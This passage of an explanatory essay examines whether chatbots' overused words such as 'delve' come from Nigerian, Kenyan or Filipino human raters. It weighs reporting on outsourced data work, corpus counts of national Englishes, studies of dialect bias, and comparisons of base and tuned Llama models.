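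| Llama 2 chat models (Meta, 2023) | 27,540 | About 1.4 million comparisons, plus 1.5 million from public collections | From unnamed vendors | None given with the data |

The public collections that Meta added include Anthropic's comparisons and two sets from OpenAI. The choices of Anthropic's mostly American raters therefore influenced a Meta chatbot. Such shared data may be one reason ChatGPT and Llama seem to overuse many of the same words.

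For Llama 3, Meta kept a similar procedure and encouraged raters to improve the answer they had chosen (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Editing, like writing a demonstration, puts some of a rater's own phrasing into the training data.

### What Sama's workers did

The best-known reporting on Kenya is about a different job. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for *TIME*, Perrigo (2023) described how OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi, beginning in November 2021. About three dozen people, in three teams, read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector for such text and later built it into ChatGPT. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed this and said the work had also helped to remove toxic passages from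 training text.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 of that. Three workers told Perrigo that they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. All four workers he interviewed described lasting mental harm. OpenAI had signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, but Sama ended the work eight months early and delivered its last labels in March 2022.

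The labels may have changed which passages later models trained on, but deleting descriptions of abuse seems unlikely to make a model write "delve". The contracts show that Kenyans worked on ChatGPT, though Perrigo does not describe anyone writing demonstrations or comparing answers.

People understandably confuse the two jobs. A later *TIME* piece by Perrigo says Richard Mathenge petitioned Kenya's parliament with three "former ChatGPT colleagues", a fair description that doesn't specify what they did on ChatGPT. Some people also moved between employers. In *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*, Okinyi (2024) writes that he worked both at Sama and for Remotasks, the website Scale AI uses to hire people for small tasks.

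### Remotasks in Kenya and Nigeria

Scale's Remotasks platform is a more promising place to look for Kenyan raters, because Scale supplied some of the people who rated InstructGPT. For *AI Is a Lot of Work*, published by *The Verge* and *New York* magazine, Dzieza (2023) interviewed more than two dozen data workers around the world. Many of the Kenyan tasks he describes did not involve prose. New recruits in Nairobi drew boxes around motorcycles in laser scans and worked out which room a robot vacuum cleaner was in. Dzieza signed up himself and found 43 pages of rules for labelling clothes in photographs.

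The chatbot rater he follows most closely, whom he calls Anna, lived in Texas. She earned about $14 an hour talking all day to Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot, and picking the better of its two replies at each turn.

Two of his Kenyan interviewees did work closer to what the theory requires. One, whom he calls Victor, had done a task whose instructions were nearly identical to OpenAI's. Dzieza concludes that Victor had likely been training ChatGPT, for about $3 an hour. This links Kenya to ChatGPT's training more directly than the Sama contracts do, but the link rests on the similarity of the instructions, and Dzieza does not describe the task.

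The other man was certainly rating a chatbot's answers, on seven criteria. He also had accounts in several countries, and he was getting ChatGPT to do the rating for him. Ratings made this way would pass on ChatGPT's preferences rather than a Kenyan's. If the practice was common, one chatbot's vocabulary could have spread to another through people who were supposed to supply human judgement.

Dzieza found other workers who rented proxy servers and bought fake identity documents to appear to be in Singapore, the Netherlands or Mississippi. Victor earned double the Kenyan rate by taking tasks meant for Malaysia. A company's own records may therefore be wrong about where its raters live, including any "US-based" workers it recruits online, although Dzieza's examples come from Remotasks, not Anthropic's project.

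The evidence for Nigeria is thinner. The news site Context interviewed a rater in Jibowu who worked for Hugo, a Chicago company. He described an eight-hour day tracked to the second, with penalties for failing to keep his mouse active. His account supports the idea that raters work under time pressure. But "rater" is a common job title in data work, so the title doesn't establish that he compared chatbot answers, or for which client.

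### The withdrawal of March 2024

Work began leaving Kenya well before Scale closed its site there. At the end of 2022, a Nairobi trainer whom Dzieza calls Joe learned that Remotasks was shutting its training camps. He heard from colleagues that the tasks were going to Nepal, India and the Philippines.

Jon Gold, citing the news site Rest of World, reported that the company cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024. Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* quotes an email telling Kenyan workers that Remotasks was "discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8, 2024". *African AI data workers are being locked out* (Alex, 2024) also mentions reports of blocks in Rwanda and South Africa. According to Okinyi, Remotasks closed thousands of African accounts.

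Scale later gave the news agency AFP a different explanation. It acknowledged that it had reduced its presence in Kenya but said it had closed accounts because workers had broken its rules. That may be true of some accounts, but it doesn't explain why an email about ending operations in a location mentions no misconduct.

Nigerians also have trouble joining Outlier, a better-paid platform related to Remotasks. Techsoma, an African technology news site, reports that Outlier's app rejects Nigerian phone numbers at registration.

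When Hern's column appeared on 16 April 2024, Remotasks had already been closed to Kenyan workers for more than five weeks. This doesn't count against his theory, since the chatbots he was writing about had learned from earlier data. Researchers can compare models from before and after the closure, as one study does with two versions of Llama. But the closure is an imperfect dividing line, because tasks had been moving away for more than a year and some Kenyans knew how to keep working under a false location.

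### What the guidelines asked for

The guidelines that OpenAI and Anthropic have published cover content in detail but contain little about vocabulary. Ouyang and colleagues print part of the instructions for their final evaluations, in which they asked for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. OpenAI told raters to favour clear language, which might lead a rater to prefer "look" to "delve", and not to reward long or rambling answers. It also reminded them that readers live in different countries, so "football" shouldn't mean American football.

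Bai and colleagues largely let raters decide what "helpful" meant, but warned them about invented facts and web links and asked them to favour politeness and friendliness. Anna rated Sparrow's replies for accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness. She also had to check that the chatbot gave no medical or financial advice and did not present itself as human. When both replies were bad, DeepMind encouraged her to write a better one, which she did about half the time.

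Raters were therefore fairly free to follow their own taste in words, as the rater-imprint explanation requires. But instructions can also create habits that don't reflect raters' taste. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much when it could have given a simple answer. They suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility and the reward model had learned to do the same. Someone who knew only that many of the raters were Filipino might have attributed the hedging to Filipino manners.

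### Specialists and automated graders

By 2023 the better-paid work was going to people with specialized knowledge. In May of that year Scale was advertising $45 an hour for teaching chatbots law and $25 for teaching them poetry. A rival, Surge AI, told Dzieza that it had 100,000 workers, and its customers included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Most of the workers he interviewed from platforms that appeared to belong to Surge lived in the United States.

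Surge had already argued that raters' familiarity with American English matters. Google had asked workers in India to sort Reddit comments by emotion. Surge had people who knew American internet culture redo the work, and they judged that 30 per cent of the original labels were wrong. The workers in India had labelled a sarcastic comment about cold McDonald's as love. Surge sells this kind of expertise, so it had an interest in the result, and Google had given its workers the comments without context. Even so, this is a believable case of raters' backgrounds affecting the data. It is very different from Hern's theory, because the raters misread other people's English and did not pass on their own.

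Developers now also use chatbots as raters. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on reward models, researchers gave language models the same guideline as their human raters, with up to eight worked examples. These models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. When the researchers adapted the guideline, they removed sentences about using language models, so the human raters had evidently needed rules about that.

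*TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data, compares human raters with language models used as graders on 300 samples. Pairs of human raters agreed nearly 80 per cent of the time. Human raters and language models agreed about as often, and in one pairing 90.33 per cent of the time. The language models agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time.

Agreement at this level suggests that the graders are competent, but it shows almost nothing about which words they prefer. A rater who chooses a particular wording 52.4 per cent of the time differs from a rater with no preference in only about one choice in 40, which is too small a difference to notice in a test of 300 samples. Because language models agree with one another so often, pooling their choices may cancel fewer of their quirks than pooling people's choices does. The nationality of a recent model's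 human raters may therefore matter less than which older chatbots did the grading and who rated those chatbots.

### What the companies keep secret

OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic would not tell Dzieza how many people rated their models, what they were paid or where they lived. People in the industry told him that data buyers insist on confidentiality because the work reveals too much about the systems they are developing. Workers commonly sign non-disclosure agreements, according to AFP, and many don't know which company they are working for. Anna asked her chatbot and found out that it belonged to DeepMind.

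Five members of the African Content Moderators Union asked their employers for the personal data held on them, hoping to uncover the networks of subcontractors, according to a Rest of World report relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Such requests might reveal who employed whom, but not what share of the raters' choices for a model came from each country. OpenAI has not published the countries of ChatGPT-3.5's raters or the answers they wrote and chose.

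## Chatbot English compared with Nigerian, Kenyan and Philippine English

Researchers do not have access to the raters' own answers, so they have had to work from public text. Linguists have spent decades collecting samples of English country by country. These samples can help show whether Nigerians, Kenyans and Filipinos use "delve" and similar words more than other people do, and whether a chatbot's writing resembles the English of any of these countries.

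### How often people in each country use the words

Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English (ICE), a set of national collections, most with about a million words. Their 21 overused words were not especially frequent in any variety, and they concluded that this initial analysis did not support Hern's hypothesis.

The search is reasonable evidence that no variety uses the whole set of 21 words far more than the others, but poor evidence about "delve". In the news text that Juzek and Ward used for comparison, the 21 words together appear about 68 times per million. A variety that used all of them 50% more often would have about 102 in a million words. Chance would usually move the total by only 8 or so, so the excess ought to be visible. "Delves" alone appears 0.79 times per million in the same news text, so a million words of Nigerian English would probably contain one example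 or none. Doubling the rate would raise the expected number to 1.6, which is too small a change to detect. The ICE collections also include a lot of speech, where words like "underscore" seldom come up.

Chooi comes closest to quantifying Hern's claim. He compared the written part of the Nigerian collection with a sample of the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), from which he had removed speech and television. He counted pairs of neighbouring words that contain the letters "delve" and found 5 in 400,782 pairs of Nigerian text (12.5 per million) and 22 in 7,004,385 pairs of American text (3.1 per million), so the Nigerian rate was about four times the American one.

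The comparison rests on five pairs in about 400,000 words of Nigerian writing. A count of 5 is compatible with a long-run average of roughly 2 to 12 in a sample of that size, or 4 to 29 per million words. Allowing for chance in the American count too, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 11. These ranges assume that the occurrences are independent of each other, but one writer who likes the word could have supplied most of them.

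There may be fewer than five occurrences. "We delve into" contains two pairs, "we delve" and "delve into". If Chooi's program counted both, five pairs could come from as few as three uses of the word, one of them at the edge of a stretch of text, where it has only one neighbour. Double counting would affect both countries, so the ratio would stay at about four, but it would be less certain. With 3 Nigerian uses against 11 American ones, the ratio could be anywhere from just under 1 to about 18, a range that now includes equal use. Searching for "delve" also misses "delving".

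Chooi thinks the occurrences are too rare to support a strong conclusion. He also warns that his two collections may contain different kinds of text, and we can estimate the size of that problem from Juzek and Ward's counts. The table shows combined figures for "delve", "delves" and "delved" in several bodies of text. For Chooi's collections, the lower figure assumes that every use of the word appeared in two pairs.

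| Text | Uses of "delve", "delves" and "delved" per million words |
|---|---|
| Written Nigerian English (Chooi) | 6 to 12 |
| Written American English (Chooi) | 1.6 to 3.1 |
| Abstracts on arXiv | 7.6 |
| News and transcripts | 3.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1 |
| Abstracts on PubMed | 1.5 |
| Abstracts written by ChatGPT-3.5 | 209 |

Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists on arXiv use the word about five times as often as biomedical researchers on PubMed. This gap is larger than the one Chooi found between Nigeria and the United States, and it has no obvious connection to nationality. Some of it may come from chatbots, since both collections include text from 2024. A difference in text type could therefore explain all of Nigeria's higher rate.

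The most common words show signs of such a difference. Chooi found word pairs including "I was", "and then" and "do you" more often in the American sample, and pairs including "of the", "by the" and "such as" more often in the Nigerian one. People everywhere write "and then I was" in stories and blogs, and "such as" in essays and reports. Chooi looked online for Nigerian and American collections with matching contents but found none.

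Word choice also changes over time, which makes it risky to compare countries sampled in different decades. The Kenyan part of ICE dates from 1999 and the Nigerian part from 2014. *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, reports that "explore" has been gaining on "investigate" in biomedical papers for about 25 years, and chatbots existed for very little of that time. The post also shows that "delve" is rare. Even in the partial figures for 2024, when the word was most fashionable, 5,526 PubMed records contained it, compared with 108,616 for "explore".

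Even if the fourfold difference is real, copying Nigerian prose would not be enough to explain the overuse, because ChatGPT-3.5 used the word in abstracts 17 to 34 times as often as the Nigerian writers did.

A much larger collection could settle the question of use. The Corpus of Global Web-Based English (GloWbE) has about 1.9 billion words from 20 countries, including Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines. *Corpora and AI / LLMs*, a page on the site that hosts it, says GloWbE is about 100 times the size of ICE and that almost none of the page's comparisons would be possible with a collection that small. At the news rate of 3.6 per million, 40 million words from one country would contain about 145 uses of "delve", enough to detect a difference of about 25 per cent. The site lets visitors chart any word by country, but Juzek and Ward, and also Chooi, relied on ICE for their Nigerian figures.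 Neither search isolated business English, where Hern said the difference lay.

### Formal writing and school English

The claim about Nigerian English often covers more than the verb "delve". In the essay that ayjay quotes, the writer says that people in Nigeria more ordinarily speak in a grand, formal style, so "delve" attracts no attention there. Contractions are easier to check than rare vocabulary, because every page offers dozens of chances to write "it is" or "it's".

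Chooi's account of the formal English taught in Nigerian schools draws on earlier scholarship. Farooq Kperogi, for example, observed in 2010 that Nigerians use "colloquial English" to mean bad English. Chooi's own word pairs fit this, since "it is" and "is not" were more common in the Nigerian text, and "it's a" and "it's not" were more common in the American text. But text type is again a problem, because a sample with more stories and blogs would have more contractions whatever its country.

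Chooi also reports contrary evidence from a survey of students at the University of Jos, in central Nigeria, which Johnson Ebibi and colleagues published in 2018. It found that 87 per cent of the students used contractions in their writing. Chooi replies that nobody would run such a survey unless contractions still carried a stigma. That is a weak argument against an 87 per cent result, particularly as online raters are likely to resemble those students more than their teachers. A stigma could still matter, since people often avoid in paid work the language they use with friends, but a survey of students' own writing can't show how they would judge a chatbot's.

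*Corpora and AI / LLMs* gives GloWbE figures from 13 countries for one marker of informal English, "like" used to introduce a remark, as in "and I was like". It is most common in the United States, at 2.32 per million words. Nigeria has 1.34, which is more than Australia (1.10), the Philippines (1.09) or New Zealand (0.77). On this measure, Nigerians on the web write less formally than New Zealanders. The page also reports how two chatbots scored each country from 0 to 10 for the same construction. ChatGPT-4o gave Australia 6 and Nigeria 1.5, and Google's Gemini gave them 5 and 1. These scores matched Nigerian English's reputation for formality but not its actual usage, at least for this construction. People who describe Nigerian English from a distance may be making the same mistake.

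Nigerians may still have a distinctive formal style. A country can have relaxed blogs and very stiff business letters, and the letters may be the better guide to how people write for an employer. Ugwuanyi and Aboh's *Nigerian English* (2025) surveys the variety's functions in official, educational, religious and media life, where most countries expect careful prose. Pulse Nigeria, a news site, reported the view of Graham's critics that colonial rule had compelled second-language speakers of English to become purists about it. Elnathan John complained there of being forced to speak the language "better than its owners" and then hearing that nobody uses such basic words in real life. If that account is right, people would write most formally when someone else is marking their work.

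Chooi's sources are about Nigeria and may not apply equally to Kenya and the Philippines. The Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' remembers a similar emphasis on elevated prose at school, but Kenyans' letters to friends and relatives in ICE can be loose and full of local words, as in "removing maize from the shamba" (a farm plot). The Philippines was an American colony, and its schools adopted American conventions. The GloWbE counts reflect this history. Filipinos write "stop him from leaving" rather than "stop him leaving" 89 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for Americans and 37 per cent for Britons.

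### The variety that chatbots write

If Nigerian or Kenyan raters had passed their own English on to a chatbot, it might show up when the chatbot writes to Nigerians or Kenyans. Fleisig and colleagues came close to testing this in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT in 2023. They took about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and asked the model to reply. The Nigerian and Kenyan messages were letters from ICE, and the American and British ones were posts from Reddit. For each variety, they picked ten features that linguists regard as distinctive. Two of the researchers then marked which features appeared in each message and reply, and whether the spelling was American, British or neither.

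The table gives the results for six of the ten varieties. Retention is the number of features in the replies divided by the number in the messages.

| Variety | Features in messages | Features in replies | Retention | American spelling, messages | American spelling, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 295 | 230 | 78% | 47% | 52% |
| British | 291 | 210 | 72% | 4% | 33% |
| Indian | 73 | 12 | 16% | 0% | 36% |
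| Nigerian | 44 | 5.5 | 13% | 2% | 45% |
| Kenyan | 90 | 9 | 10% | 4% | 38% |
| Singaporean | 40 | 1 | 3% | 1% | 14% |

(The half comes from averaging the two reviewers.) Most of the Nigerian and Kenyan features that GPT-3.5 kept were words it repeated from the letter it was answering. When a Kenyan mentioned "nyawa-choma" (grilled meat), GPT-3.5 wrote back about "nyama choma". It introduced American and British features that the letters lacked, but never Nigerian or Kenyan ones.

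The gap between 78 per cent and 13 per cent is not decisive evidence against Nigerian influence, because the two lists contain different kinds of features. The American list includes standard grammar that educated Nigerians also use constantly in writing, such as the "-s" in "she eats" and the "is" in "the dog is barking". The Nigerian list includes dropped articles, "furnitures" and "He did not went", which a Nigerian teacher would presumably correct. The percentages therefore show that GPT-3.5 writes standard English, but not whether that standard came from Americans or from Nigerians writing carefully.

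Spelling is better evidence, because British and American spellings are both correct and a writer has to choose one. About 22 per cent of the Nigerian letters had recognisably British spelling and 2 per cent had American. Of the replies, 1 per cent had British spelling and 45 per cent had American. GPT-3.5 did much the same to British writers, although it might have been expected to follow their spelling. A model that had learned to spell from Nigerian or Kenyan demonstrations would probably not behave this way, unless company rules required American spelling or the American text in its original training outweighed the demonstrations.

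Among the eight less prestigious varieties, retention was highest for Indian, Nigerian and Kenyan English. All three countries supply data workers, which could be taken as support for the rater-imprint explanation. Fleisig and colleagues have a simpler explanation. Retention in these varieties rises with the number of people who might speak them, so it probably reflects how much of each variety was in the model's original training text. The kinds of messages also differed. Singaporean English was represented by text messages, and there is little reason for a polite reply to keep their clipped grammar.

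Christian Mair, a linguist at the University of Freiburg, describes asking ChatGPT for Nigerian English in *ChatGPT for linguists*, a set of lecture slides. He gave it a passage in international English and a list of Nigerian words to work in. It produced Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language in which "they showed support" becomes "dem dey show support". He objected that he wanted an English that anybody could understand, and got more Pidgin. After he wrote "English, please. Not Pidgin", ChatGPT produced international English with no Nigerian features. When he asked for a little local colour, it returned to Pidgin. It could, however, give correct information about Nigerian English when he asked for facts. Mair suspects that the variety is too loosely defined, and too thinly represented in text, for a model to learn it from usage.

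His experiment also shows how much the choice of test matters. On 31 January 2024 he asked ChatGPT to correct the errors in a paragraph of faultless British English. It changed "standardising" to "standardizing", "prevent this happening" to "prevent this from happening", and "help us to maintain" to "help us maintain". Mair reads this as the levelling of other standards towards the American one. The new spelling does look American, but the GloWbE figures suggest that "from" is no more American than Nigerian. In the parallel construction with "stop", Nigerians include it 88 per cent of the time and Americans 86. An editor from Lagos or Manila, or from almost any country that doesn't follow British usage, might well have added it too.

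### Understanding and opinions after tuning

Both tests examined finished chatbots. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, followed models through training to see how tuning affected different groups of English speakers. They gave the models transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other tries to guess it. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian. Each transcript stopped just before the right answer, and the model had to supply the word.

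The base models were correct only 5 to 8 per cent of the time, with similar accuracy for all three varieties. Training on demonstrations improved accuracy for every variety, but most for American English. For one version of Mistral, an openly available model, accuracy rose by 29.3 percentage points on American dialogues, 20.3 on Nigerian and 15.2 on Indian. Across the models, the gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference training, the stage that most versions of Hern's theory now rely on, had a much smaller effect.

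This is evidence about a model's comprehension, not its writing, and a person can easily understand Americans best while writing like a Nigerian. Also, only one of the four chatbots in the study, Meta's Llama 2 Chat, was trained on human choices. For the other three, GPT-4 made the choices, and chatbots also produced some of the demonstrations. Ryan and colleagues showed that tuning widened the gap, but most of their models had no human raters whose culture could have affected it.

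Llama 2 Chat is more informative, and its opinions moved away from those of Nigerians. Ryan and colleagues asked the base and tuned models 245 survey questions on topics such as politics and religion, and compared their answers with those of people in seven countries. The base model agreed with Nigerians slightly more than with Americans, by 2.5 points, but after tuning it agreed more with Americans, by 3.5 points. If Nigerians rated Llama 2, as Chooi suspects, they did not make its opinions more Nigerian. This is evidence against the idea that raters pass on their culture in general, but only modest evidence against the idea that they pass on their wording, because the published guidelines for raters cover content much more than wording.

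Raters' preferences may not always reach the chatbot. Ryan and colleagues took the reward model behind a chatbot called Starling and had it score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched that of Americans in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match). But the chatbot trained with this reward model still ranked countries much as its base model had. The researchers attribute this to a lack of such questions in training, which meant the reward could not change the answers. Vocabulary is more exposed to the reward because "delve" or "it is" could appear in an answer to almost any question, while questions about flags are rare in training.

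Research suggests that models also prefer the standard variety in languages other than English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) paired sentences in seven regional dialects with standard German versions. Every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and showed bias against them when making decisions about them. The bias was stronger when models were told that someone spoke a dialect than when they were only shown the dialect. The study examined how models judge speakers rather than how models write, but if they treat Bavarian this way, the scarcity of Nigerian forms in chatbot English may not need an explanation specific to Nigeria.

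### Would raters reward Nigerian usages?

GPT-3.5 did not introduce usages such as "equipments" into its replies, but raters who only chose between answers would seldom have seen such a form to reward. A Nigerian rater who prefers the spelling "analyse" would also seldom be able to choose it, because two answers from one model will usually both have "analyze".

Defenders of the theory also reply that raters would favour only prestige forms. People who grew up being corrected for local usages, they argue, are unlikely to reward them in a machine that is supposed to sound educated. On this view, chatbots would pick up the most formal features of the raters' English, such as "delve" and the avoidance of contractions, but not local usages such as "equipments".

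There is some evidence that speakers do react this way. After the first test, Fleisig and colleagues recruited speakers of all ten varieties, at least 11 for each, to rate GPT-3.5's replies on five-point scales. Speakers of the eight less prestigious varieties rated the replies to their own variety as 10 per cent more respectful, on average, than Americans and Britons rated theirs. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that participants may have heard standard English itself as respectful. Some speakers disliked the replies in which a model imitated their variety. One Singaporean found the exaggerated local English in a reply "slightly cringeworthy", and a speaker of African American English was disturbed by the idea of chatbots reproducing it. As paid raters, these people might choose the answer in standard English every time.

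But this reply makes the theory harder to support, because educated writers everywhere use the prestige forms, whereas "equipments" would have been evidence for Nigeria in particular. An American lawyer also avoids contractions in a brief. If raters pass only such forms on to chatbots, the theory has to be that Nigerian or Kenyan raters prefer formal wording more strongly than other raters would. Neither Fleisig's retention figures nor Mair's prompts can show that. Testing it requires a direct comparison of what people from different countries choose.

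The Nigerian and Kenyan letters lean towards British spelling, so raters from those countries who wrote demonstrations in their best English should have pushed the model slightly towards "analyse" and "favour". The model instead moved towards American spelling, which makes a strong influence from Nigerian or Kenyan demonstrations less likely. This objection doesn't apply to Filipino raters, because educated Philippine English already follows American conventions. A Filipino's formal prose may contain nothing that a reader could identify as Philippine. Filipino influence is a serious possibility, since Filipinos were also the joint largest group among the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey, but neither Fleisig and colleagues nor Ryan and colleagues included Philippine English.

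### Politeness, warmth and hedging

Raters may pass local habits of politeness on to a chatbot more easily than local vocabulary. A rater who would never reward a local word might still reward a greeting, an apology or a respectful tone that seems right in their own country. Rohit Aggarwal's guess about ChatGPT's elaborate emails was of this kind. The obvious way to check is to ask people from different countries whether a chatbot sounds natural to them.

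Fleisig and colleagues asked speakers how natural the replies sounded, and one result favours Aggarwal. Replies to Nigerian letters scored about as high as replies to Americans and Britons, or slightly higher. Scottish, Indian, Singaporean and African American speakers found theirs clearly less natural. One Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT was "almost thinking and responding like people like me", but another felt a little stereotyped. American and British participants were generally positive, though some called the replies "excessively friendly", "very formal" or "somewhat stilted".

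The rater-imprint and shared-schooling explanations both predict that a chatbot will seem stiff to Americans and natural to Nigerians. The sample is also poorly suited to distinguishing between them. Fleisig and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for survey participants that did not operate in Nigeria or Kenya, so their Nigerian and Kenyan participants lived elsewhere, mostly in Europe and North America. With about a dozen people per variety of English, small differences in naturalness mean little.

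Other results don't fit any one country's manners. A Kenyan participant found some of the replies "not as friendly", while the Americans complained that they were too friendly. Replies to Indian letters came out as the most formal and the least warm, and replies to Irish letters as the warmest. Speakers of all eight less prestigious varieties found the replies more condescending than Americans and Britons did, by 15 per cent on average. If raters from India, Kenya or Nigeria had taught GPT-3.5 their own idea of courtesy, one would expect people from those countries not to find its replies condescending.

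The models' default tone is formal, but it also shifts readily on request. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to match the style of the letter, ratings for formality fell by 14 per cent, and with GPT-4 they fell by a further 20 per cent. GPT-4's imitations came across as warmer and friendlier than GPT-3.5's, but also more stereotyped.

Hedging is harder still to trace to a country, because findings differ on whether tuning produces it. OpenAI thought its instructions about humility had made InstructGPT hedge too much. Ryan and colleagues cite a study by Tom Hosking and colleagues in which preference training made models more assertive. Different models trained under different rules could show either effect, and it would be odd to attribute both to one national culture.

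Company policy is the main alternative to raters' culture as an explanation for chatbots' politeness, much more so than for their use of "delve", since Anthropic asked its raters to favour politeness and friendliness. A Kenyan who gave a courteous answer a high rating might have been expressing Kenyan manners, following the instructions, or simply liking what most people like. Fleisig and colleagues studied finished products and could not see the rules behind them. Ryan and colleagues worked with models that other people had trained, and acknowledge that they could not test individual changes to the training procedure. To separate culture from policy, researchers would need to have raters in, say, Nairobi and Chicago judge the same answers under the same instructions, then repeat the test without the instructions about politeness.

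## Comparing models before and after training on human feedback

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can show whether a habit in a chatbot's writing appeared before or after tuning, which word counts from Nigeria or Kenya cannot show. Much of this work uses Llama because Meta releases both versions.

### Llama's continuations of scientific abstracts

In 2025 Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Llama 3.2-3B, a small model that Meta published as a base version and as a tuned version called Instruct. They gave each version the first half of each of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and asked it to continue. They then used GPT-4o to delete repetitive loops and stray remarks such as "Certainly, here is", which left 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct. A program labelled each word's part of speech and grouped its forms together, so that "underscores" counted as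 the verb "underscore". The table gives some of the steepest rises, in occurrences per million words.

| Word | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |
| theanine | 0.6 | 10.7 |

"Nuanced" appears in Base's output at a rate of 0.6 per million, which is only one or two occurrences, so the reported increase of 8,342 per cent is unreliable. The increase for "underscore", from roughly 10 occurrences to 275, is much more reliable.

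"Radar" is on the list because of the abstracts' subject matter rather than Instruct's style. Juzek and Ward found that several abstracts were about radar, and that Instruct stayed on the subject when it continued them while Base drifted off topic. "Theanine", a compound found in tea, is presumably on the list for the same reason, and about half of the words with the steepest rises appear to be topic words like these. A single abstract can produce such a result, because a model that stays on topic may repeat the topic word many times, and the statistical test treats each repetition as separate evidence. Juzek and Ward expect a larger sample to reduce the problem.

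Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did. Juzek and Ward checked these against the real second halves of the abstracts, and Instruct used 813 of them more often than the scientists had, so tuning did more than correct a shortage of these words in Base. But the comparison with Base can exaggerate the excess over human writing. In PubMed abstracts from 2020, "underscore", "underscores" and "underscoring" together appear 14.6 times per million words. Base used the verb less than a third as often as that and Instruct about 8.5 times as often, a 29-fold difference between the models. The excess over human writing is therefore at most about eightfold, and it may be less because scientists tend to say what their findings "underscore" near the end of an abstract, which is the part the models were writing.

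Juzek and Ward also collected 32 words that earlier research named as typical of chatbots, and 28 of them were among the words that Instruct used more than Base. This is better evidence than the 813, because other people chose the words, mostly with ChatGPT in mind. The 28 matches are not entirely independent, since the 32 words include four forms of "delve" and three of "underscore". Meta's tuning seems to have pushed Llama towards much the same vocabulary as ChatGPT's.

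The evidence is weaker that human feedback, rather than another part of tuning, causes the overused words. Meta also trained Instruct on demonstrations, the use of software tools and safety. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause overused words, which leaves the raters' choices as the most plausible source. In their experiment, people slightly preferred abstracts containing such words. But their argument assumes that the other training does not cause the overuse, and comparing Base with Instruct does not test that assumption.

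### How predictable ChatGPT's prose is to Llama

Their earlier paper approached the matter from the other direction. Instead of having Llama write, Juzek and Ward had it read 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT-3.5's versions of the same abstracts, and measured how uncertain it was about each next word. The measure is entropy. If a model gives each possible next word $w$ the probability $p(w)$, its entropy at that point in the text is

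$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w)\log p(w)$$

Entropy is zero when the model gives all its probability to one next word, and it rises as the model spreads that probability over more words. The table gives the average entropy per word for three generations of Llama.

| Model | Human text, base | ChatGPT text, base | Human text, chat | ChatGPT text, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.616 | 1.633 | 1.051 | 0.886 |
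| Llama 3 | 1.862 | 1.928 | 1.174 | 1.165 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.854 | 1.838 | 1.731 | 1.653 |

Abstracts by ChatGPT and by humans were about equally predictable to the base version of Llama 2. Tuning lowered the model's entropy on both, by 0.75 on ChatGPT's abstracts and 0.57 on the human ones. Because the base and tuned versions share an architecture, Juzek and Ward conclude that architecture is probably not the main cause of the overused words and that demonstrations or preference training might be.

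Most of the fall in entropy has no bearing on style, because tuning made Llama more confident about human prose too. The relevant part is the extra fall on ChatGPT's text, which shrinks from 0.18 for Llama 2 to 0.08 for Llama 3 and 0.06 for Llama 3.1. The test also doesn't isolate vocabulary, and Juzek and Ward acknowledge that the sentence patterns in ChatGPT's abstracts might account for the difference. Another limitation is that entropy measures how confident a model is, not whether it predicted the right word. The result suggests that Meta's tuning brought Llama closer to ChatGPT's prose in some respect, which is consistent with the word counts.

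### Grammar, and what base models already do

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected 12,000 English texts, including news, fiction, academic articles, blogs and television scripts. They gave models about 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the models' writing with what the human author had written next, looking at more than vocabulary. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of two sizes of Llama 3.

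The tuned models used present participle clauses at two to five times the human rate, as in GPT-4o's "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". They used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. The Llama base models were much closer to the human rates. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama had much the same style. One type of classifier, using only grammatical and rhetorical features, could tell a tuned model's text from a person's more than 90 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was only about 75 per cent for the base models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

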